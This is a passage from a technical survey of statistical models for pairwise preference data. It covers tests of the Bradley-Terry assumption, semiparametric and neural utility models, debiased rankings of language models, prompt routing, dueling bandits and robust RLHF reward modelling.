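Seshadri and Ugander also prove lower bounds on the number of choices that any test of independence needs. Let δ be the distance between the true choice probabilities and the closest ones that satisfy independence, measured by the largest difference in the probability of any event. To detect every violation of size δ among n candidates, a test that covers all subsets needs exponentially many choices in n, while a test that covers only pairs needs at least on the order of n/δ². With 50 candidates and δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the bounds are roughly 800 million choices for all subsets and 5,000 for pairs.

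These figures apply to the violations that are hardest to detect. A researcher who suspects a specific violation, such as vote splitting between paraphrases, can test for it with far fewer choices. The bound for all subsets is so large because people could violate independence in a different way in each subset.

For pairwise comparisons, Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, give a practical test that works for the logistic link, the normal link and others. They fit the utilities to half of the comparisons, then use the other half to estimate the total squared error in the predicted win probabilities. They simulate data from models that satisfy the assumption to find how large this estimate can get by chance. If annotators compare every pair of n candidates k times, the smallest root-mean-square error that any test can reliably detect is of order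 1/√(nk). With 20 candidates and 100 comparisons per pair, this is about two percentage points, ignoring constants. Pooling the pairs helps considerably, since a single win rate estimated from 100 comparisons has a standard error of up to five points.

Makur and Singh applied the test to votes between chatbots, repeatedly splitting the data at random. The statistic exceeded the 95% threshold in about 10% of splits for small groups of the most frequently compared chatbots, and in about 60% for 21 chatbots. They conclude that the Thurstone model, which uses the normal link, fits the nine most frequently compared chatbots well but deviates significantly for 21. Larger groups can also make small errors easier to detect, which may explain part of the increase. The test also distinguished between the answer shown first and the one shown second, so a habit of favoring the first answer would register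 as a deviation from the model.

Passing or failing a test does not establish whether a model ranks the candidates correctly. With enough comparisons, a test can reject a model for errors too small to matter, and with too few it can miss errors that reverse the ranking. If the test rejects the model, the analyst still has to check whether a better model changes the order of the candidates.

### Faults that leave no trace

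Some faults can't be detected, no matter how many comparisons of the same kind the analyst collects. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, note that no test can determine whether pairs that nobody compared follow the model. If the compared pairs form no loops, free utilities can fit any win rates between 0% and 100%, so neither the curl nor Singh and Davidov's statistic can detect a misfit. Most preference datasets for language models are close to this case because they have only one or two pairs per prompt. Shared features make some testing possible, because the same weights must fit the choices for many prompts.

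Some checks can miss a fault completely, as in the example of the polite and accurate answers, where differences in accuracy are harder to judge. Reweighting doesn't change the fitted model, because it already reproduces both win rates against the baseline answer. Adding squares and products of the features doesn't reveal the fault either, because both features take only the values 0 and 1 and no answer is both polite and accurate. But about 100 direct comparisons between the two answers would reveal it, by putting the observed win rate nearly four standard errors from the model's prediction.

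If each person always picks the option they like better, as in the 55% and 45% groups, researchers can't learn how strongly people prefer an option, even by asking about new pairs. They have to ask a different kind of question, such as whether someone would choose their second choice for certain or a gamble with a 50% chance of their best option and a 50% chance of their worst.

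## Which models assume less, and what do they cost?

An analyst who finds that a shared utility model is wrong can drop the failed assumption and keep the others. Earlier sections covered isotonic regression for utilities that are not weighted sums, voting rules for groups that disagree, and choice models for subsets whose options affect each other. The methods in this section relax the noise model, the utility function, or the assumption that any utility fits. Most of them need more comparisons than a linear Bradley-Terry model, and some need data that preference datasets rarely contain.

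### Linear utility with unknown noise

Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, keep a linear utility gap but leave the noise distribution unspecified. Each candidate has a merit θ, and candidate i beats candidate j when

θᵢ − θⱼ + η·z + x > ε.

Here z lists ordinary features of the comparison, such as which basketball team is at home, and ε is noise with mean zero. The *special regressor* x is a feature whose weight is fixed at 1. It must vary continuously over a range wide enough to outweigh the merits, the other features and the noise.

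Write u for the utility gap without x, so that i wins when x is greater than ε − u. Let y be 1 if i wins and 0 otherwise, and let f(x | z) be the density of x given the other features. For each comparison, the method computes

Y = (y − 1[x > 0]) / f(x | z),

where 1[x > 0] equals 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the density turns the average over comparisons into an ordinary integral over x. For a given ε, the integral of 1[x > ε − u] − 1[x > 0] is u − ε, and the noise averages zero, so the average of Y is u. The analyst can therefore estimate the merits and weights by least squares, whatever the shape of the noise. The density is usually unknown, so Song and colleagues estimate it by smoothing the data.

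They note that the noise may even depend on z, as long as it doesn't depend on x once z is known. This could correct the ranking of the polite and accurate answers, which the Bradley-Terry model reversed because accuracy was harder to judge. Suppose that every comparison with the baseline also includes a random payment x, possibly negative, for choosing the answer, and that one unit of money is worth one unit of utility. The table shows what the method would estimate with unlimited data.

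| Range of payments | Polite answer | Accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| −20 to 20 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
| **True utility** | **1** | **2** |

The ranking is still wrong when the payments are small. Large payments correct it, but the payment alone then decides most comparisons, so the estimates are noisy. After 10,000 comparisons of the accurate answer with the baseline, the estimate of 1.97 would have a standard error of about 0.15, compared with 0.02 for the Bradley-Terry model's wrong estimate of 0.5.

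Song and colleagues prove that their estimates converge as the number of candidates grows, even if each pair meets only a fixed number of times. They compared their method with a Bradley-Terry likelihood in simulations with about 100 candidates and one comparison per pair. With normal noise, the likelihood overestimated one candidate's merit by 0.09 and that of a candidate with twice the merit by 0.17, while the new method's biases were below 0.01. With standard logistic noise, the new method's biases were 0.04 and 0.07, and the likelihood's were about 0.01.

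With normal noise, the likelihood's errors were roughly proportional to merit, so they stretched the scale without changing the order. The test was also harder on the Bradley-Terry model than ordinary use would be, because the researchers fixed its weight on x at 1, which fixes the size of the noise. One of the noise distributions meant to violate the model's assumptions was logistic with a smaller spread, which a Bradley-Terry model with a free weight on x would fit exactly.

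A suitable special regressor can be hard to find. In an analysis of 1,230 basketball games from the 2018–19 NBA season, Song and colleagues used the difference between the two teams' recent win percentages, which always lies between −1 and 1. The estimated merits differed by as much as 1.98, so the regressor's range was too narrow to meet the method's conditions. The ranking was still plausible, with the Milwaukee Bucks (60 wins) first and the New York Knicks (17 wins) last, but it largely followed the number of wins.

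### A learned effect of context

Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, instead keep the Plackett-Luce noise model and relax the utility function. Candidate j's utility in a comparison is

uⱼ + f(xⱼ),

where uⱼ is a fixed score for the candidate, xⱼ describes its circumstances in that comparison, and f is a neural network. Maximum likelihood fits the scores and the network together.

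Their example has three tennis players, a, b and c, with fixed scores of 1, 0 and −1. Being 25 adds 3 to a player's utility, and being 20 or 30 adds nothing.

| Match | Ages | Utilities | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 25 and 25 | 4 and 3 | a wins 73% |
| b against c | 25 and 20 | 3 and −1 | b wins 98% |
| c against a | 25 and 30 | 2 and 1 | c wins 73% |

The likely results form a cycle, although each one follows from a utility. A linear age effect couldn't produce this cycle, because c is always five years younger than a. The third match takes place five years after the other two, and on any given day the model ranks the players in a single order. It can therefore explain cycles that come from mixing contexts, but not cycles within one context.

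Luo and colleagues prove that, with N comparisons of n candidates, the error is at most of order

N^(−β/(2β+d)) + √(n/N),

up to logarithmic factors. The second term is the usual cost of estimating one score per candidate. The first is the cost of learning f, where d is the number of context features and β measures how smooth f is. If β is 2, halving the first term takes eight times as much data with two features and 128 times as much with ten.

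They also tested the model on 21,385 professional tennis matches among 389 players, with 66 features such as the playing surface, the players' ages and their recent serving statistics. They trained it on matches up to June 2023 and tested it on matches from June 2024 to July 2025.

| Model | Winners predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, one score per player | 60.7% |
| Player scores and a linear effect of the features | 63.4% |
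| Neural network without player scores | 63.8% |
| Player scores and a neural network | 64.6% |

The linear effect accounts for about 70% of the total improvement over the plain Bradley-Terry model. The error bound gives no useful guarantee here, because halving its first term would take about 34 billion times as much data with 66 features and β = 2. The network's success suggests that the true effect is much simpler than the worst case the bound allows.

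### Choosing what to estimate

Another approach defines the ranking directly from the win probabilities, without assuming that a utility produced them. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) uses μ(x) to denote the probabilities of each outcome for every pair of language models on prompt x. The analyst chooses a function F that turns these probabilities into scores, then estimates the average of F(μ(x)) over prompts.

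They give three main choices for F. The *Borda score* is a candidate's average win rate against the others. The *Bradley-Terry projection* fits utilities to the log-odds by least squares, as the Hodge decomposition does, with equal weight on every pair. *Rank centrality* uses a random process that keeps switching from one candidate to another, with probability proportional to how often the new candidate beats the old one. A candidate's score is the share of time the process spends on it in the long run.

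None of these scores depends on how often annotators compared each pair, which removes one source of arbitrary rankings. But the choice of F can change which response wins. In the earlier example, 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Borda score | Rank centrality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55.0% | 43% |
| B | 72.5% | 35% |
| C | 22.5% | 22% |

B has the highest Borda score, but A has the highest rank centrality score, as Frauen and colleagues define it, because the random walk always moves to A when it leaves B. More comparisons would make both sets of scores more precise but wouldn't show which set to use. The Bradley-Terry projection doesn't exist here, because B always beats C and the log-odds of a certain win are infinite.

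### How debiasing works

Once the target is fixed, an analyst could train any machine learning model to predict the win probabilities and put its predictions into F. This *plug-in* estimate passes the model's mistakes on to the ranking, and its confidence intervals ignore them. Debiasing uses the annotators' answers a second time to measure and subtract those mistakes:

1. Split the data into several parts. Predict the win probabilities in each part with a model trained only on the other parts, since a model can memorize its own training data and leave almost no visible errors.
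2. Compute F from the predictions for each prompt.
3. For each comparison that annotators made, take the outcome minus its predicted probability. Divide this by the probability that annotators would see the pair, so that rarely compared pairs count fully. Multiply it by how fast F changes with that pair's win probability.
4. Add these corrections to the scores from step 2 and average over all prompts. The spread of the corrected scores across prompts gives the confidence intervals.

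Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 20% chance of going to an annotator, and 200 do. A poorly trained model predicts that chatbot A beats chatbot B with probability 70% on every prompt, but A wins only 120 of the 200 comparisons. The plug-in estimate is 70%, with an interval of zero width because the predictions never vary. The outcomes minus the predictions sum to 120 − 140 = −20. Dividing by 0.2 and then by 1,000 gives a correction of −10 percentage points, so the debiased estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 53% to 67%. A model that predicted which prompts A wins would leave smaller errors to correct and give a narrower interval.

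For win rates, the correction removes the bias completely if the analyst knows how likely annotators were to see each pair. For other choices of F, the remaining bias is proportional to the square of the model's error. With 10,000 prompts, a typical error of 0.1 in the predicted probabilities leaves a bias of order 0.01, about the same size as the sampling error. The intervals are therefore valid in large samples if the model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), a much weaker requirement than the usual n^(−1/2).

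Frauen and colleagues tested this on simulated data with wins, losses and ties, using the same trained model for both estimates. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true scores for samples of 1,000 to 3,000 prompts.

| Score | Plug-in | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 15–20% | 94–97% |
| Bradley-Terry projection | 5–9% | 85–90% |
| Rank centrality | 5–12% | 91–95% |

Debiasing also cut the estimation error by about half or more. The intervals for the Bradley-Terry projection were still somewhat too narrow, probably because log-odds change sharply when a probability is near 0% or 100%. On 32,980 Arena prompts with votes on 20 chatbots, the plug-in and debiased rankings were similar, but the plug-in intervals had almost no width.

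Debiasing also has limits. If annotators had only a 0.1% chance of seeing some pair, a single judgment about it would count 1,000 times, and the estimate would become unstable. The method also assumes that, given the recorded context, whether annotators compare a pair doesn't depend on which candidate they would prefer. If users vote mainly when one answer annoys them, the corrected estimate will still be biased.

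### What the Bradley-Terry assumption saves

Suppose chatbots A and B are equally good and C is four units of utility worse, so it loses to each of them 98% of the time. Annotators compare each pair equally often. The Bradley-Terry projection estimates the gap between A and B as

(2 × log-odds of A over B + log-odds of A over C − log-odds of B over C) / 3.

The last two terms are very noisy because C almost never wins. Maximum likelihood gives them little weight and relies on the direct comparisons between A and B. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the projection needs about 3.7 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

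In simulations by Frauen and colleagues, a debiased estimator that assumed the Bradley-Terry model was also the most accurate when the assumption held. When the preferences deviated from the model, the debiased projection did better.

*Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption but lets each language model's utility be any function of the prompt that a neural network can learn accurately enough. It estimates the average utility gap between two language models over a chosen domain, such as medical questions. Annotators may never have compared those two models directly, so the correction to this estimate has to combine prediction errors from other pairs.

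Zhang and colleagues choose the weights using a random walk between language models that annotators have compared. The probability of each step is proportional to the information in a comparison of that pair. With A, B and C, a walk at B would move straight to A 93% of the time, so the method hardly uses the noisy comparisons with C. They prove that these weights give the smallest possible variance in large samples. The weight for each pair is the difference between two numbers, one for each language model, so for 50 language models the analyst has to estimate 50 functions of the prompt instead of up to 1,225.

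Their method can also adjust for differences between the prompts in the data and the prompts of interest. But when two language models have never been compared directly, the estimated gap between them depends on adding up the gaps along a chain of models that have been, which is valid only if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Even a flexible utility function cannot represent preferences that form a cycle within a single context.

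### A fixed target for prompt routing

A *prompt router* sends each prompt to the language model most likely to answer it well. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) trains one with an algorithm that chooses which pairs to compare. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, an ordinary fit would depend on which pairs were compared, so two runs of the algorithm could estimate different rankings.

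They avoid this by defining the target before collecting any data. For each prompt x, the target utilities are the KL projection of the true win probabilities onto the Bradley-Terry model, with a weight ρ on each pair that the analyst chooses in advance. If mₐᵦ(x) is the true probability that a beats b, the utilities solve

Σᵦ ρₐᵦ [σ(θₐ(x) − θᵦ(x)) − mₐᵦ(x)] = 0

for every language model a. Because the projection happens separately for each prompt, utility can change with the prompt in any way.

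After a short period of random comparisons, the algorithm selects each pair with probability proportional to m(1 − m), using the current estimate of m. It therefore chooses an evenly matched pair about 2.8 times as often as one that splits 90% to 10%. A debiased estimate then corrects for the uneven sampling. Roy and colleagues prove that the router's expected loss after T comparisons is of order 1/√T, and that no method can achieve a faster rate in general.

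This settles what the algorithm estimates when the model is wrong, but the analyst still has to justify the weights. With equal weights, the target is the Borda ranking for each prompt, which has the drawbacks described earlier. The router could fail to pick a language model that the majority prefers to every other, and adding a copy of one language model could change which of the others it picks. The bias correction can't prevent either result, because it only moves the estimate towards the projection.

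In the simulations, the new sampling rule often did much better than choosing pairs at random. Fitting each pair's win probability separately also beat a joint Bradley-Terry fit in two settings where that model held. In a setting where it didn't hold, many methods ended with similar losses, so the simulations don't show that separate fitting is most useful when the model is wrong.

Roy and colleagues then replayed existing votes on chatbots and measured how often the learned ranking agreed with individual votes. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, agreement after 100 comparisons was nearly 80% when the new rule chose the pairs and barely above chance when they were chosen at random. On recent Arena votes between five strong language models, neither rule did much better than chance after 300 comparisons. Because some pairs had no votes, the researchers used an ordinary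 joint Bradley-Terry fit throughout. The experiments therefore support the sampling rule but do not test the protection against a wrong model.

### Neural utilities in active data collection

Most algorithms for *contextual dueling bandits*, which are contextual bandits with pairwise comparisons, assume that utility is linear. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear function with a neural network.

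The algorithm first picks the context that contains the most uncertain pair of candidates. It then compares the candidate with the highest estimated utility against a challenger that has either a high estimate or a very uncertain one. After each answer, it retrains the network. To measure uncertainty, it treats the network as a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output at the start of training.

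Verma and colleagues prove that, after T comparisons, the loss in the worst context is at most of order √(d̃/T), up to logarithmic factors. The *effective dimension* d̃ measures how many directions the gradient features cover, and the bound is useful only if d̃ grows more slowly than T. The proof requires extremely wide networks. For 1,000 comparisons, the network would need a width of at least 10²⁴ units, ignoring constants and logarithms, to keep the proof's approximation error below 1.

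The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, which the theorem doesn't cover. With 20 features, ten candidates, and utilities that were squares, sines or cosines of a weighted sum, the algorithm usually outperformed the others, including some that also used neural networks. The simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The results support dropping the linearity assumption, but they don't test dropping the noise model or the shared utility.

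### A preference model beside the utility model

A preference model without utilities predicts directly which of two responses to a prompt people prefer. It can represent cyclic preferences, but it doesn't give the single score that standard reinforcement learning needs. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the utility model and uses a more flexible preference model to make the utility model's training less noisy.

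They first train the auxiliary preference model and then fit the utility model to a loss with three parts:

loss on the real answers − loss the auxiliary model expects on the same pairs + loss it expects on new pairs from the reference policy.

Developers can draw as many new pairs from the reference policy as they like. If the real pairs came from the same policy, the last two parts have equal averages, so they cancel in large samples. In a finite dataset, they correct for chance variation in which pairs annotators saw.

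When the utility model is correct, this method converges to the right weights if either the reference policy or the auxiliary model is also correct, a property statisticians call *double robustness*. Ye and colleagues prove that when the utility model is wrong, the method converges to the same weights as ordinary training, but with less variance, so double robustness does not protect against a wrong utility model.

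In the example with three answer lengths, a perfect auxiliary model would reduce the standard error of the fitted weight from 0.0149 to 0.0137, given 10,000 comparisons and equally common pairs. The weight would still converge to the wrong value, 0.43. If the utility model were correct, the auxiliary model would not reduce the standard error in large samples, because the mix of pairs would no longer affect the value the weight converges to.

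Ye and colleagues report that their method's responses won 77% to 81% of comparisons with existing methods' responses on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. According to their theorems, any such gain in large samples must come from lower variance. To remove the permanent error too, a developer would need to use a better utility model or train the policy directly on the preference model.

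### When a linear model beats a flexible one

Part of a linear model's squared error is of order d/n and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The rest comes from any curve or interaction the model can't represent, and more comparisons don't reduce it. A flexible model avoids this second part, but its error shrinks more slowly. In Rawat's job-search simulation, the neural network needed 200 times as many comparisons as the correct formula.

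The rates that Luo and colleagues prove allow a rough comparison of the linear and flexible models when the linear formula is slightly wrong. Suppose the linear model's permanent error in utility is 0.1 and the true function has smoothness β = 2. Ignoring constants, the squared errors are d/n + 0.01 for the linear model and n^(−4/(4+d)) for the flexible one. We leave out the error from estimating the candidates' own scores because it is the same for both.

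| Context features | Data needed to halve the flexible model's error | Comparisons before the flexible model wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times as much | About 700 |
| 5 | 23 times as much | About 30,000 |
| 10 | 128 times as much | About 10 million |

The thresholds depend on the constants, but they rise very quickly with the number of features. The rates are also worst-case, and the tennis network beat the linear model using 66 features and far fewer than 10 million matches. An analyst can fit both models and see which predicts better on held-out data, preferably with a mix of pairs similar to the one the decision involves.

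Even when the linear model is less accurate overall, its ranking may be good enough. If its estimate of each candidate's utility is off by at most 0.1, it will correctly order any two candidates whose true utilities differ by more than 0.2. For a closer decision between two chatbots on one kind of prompt, comparing them directly can take much less data than fitting a flexible model of every context. With about 1,600 votes between the two, their utility gap can be estimated with a standard error of 0.05.
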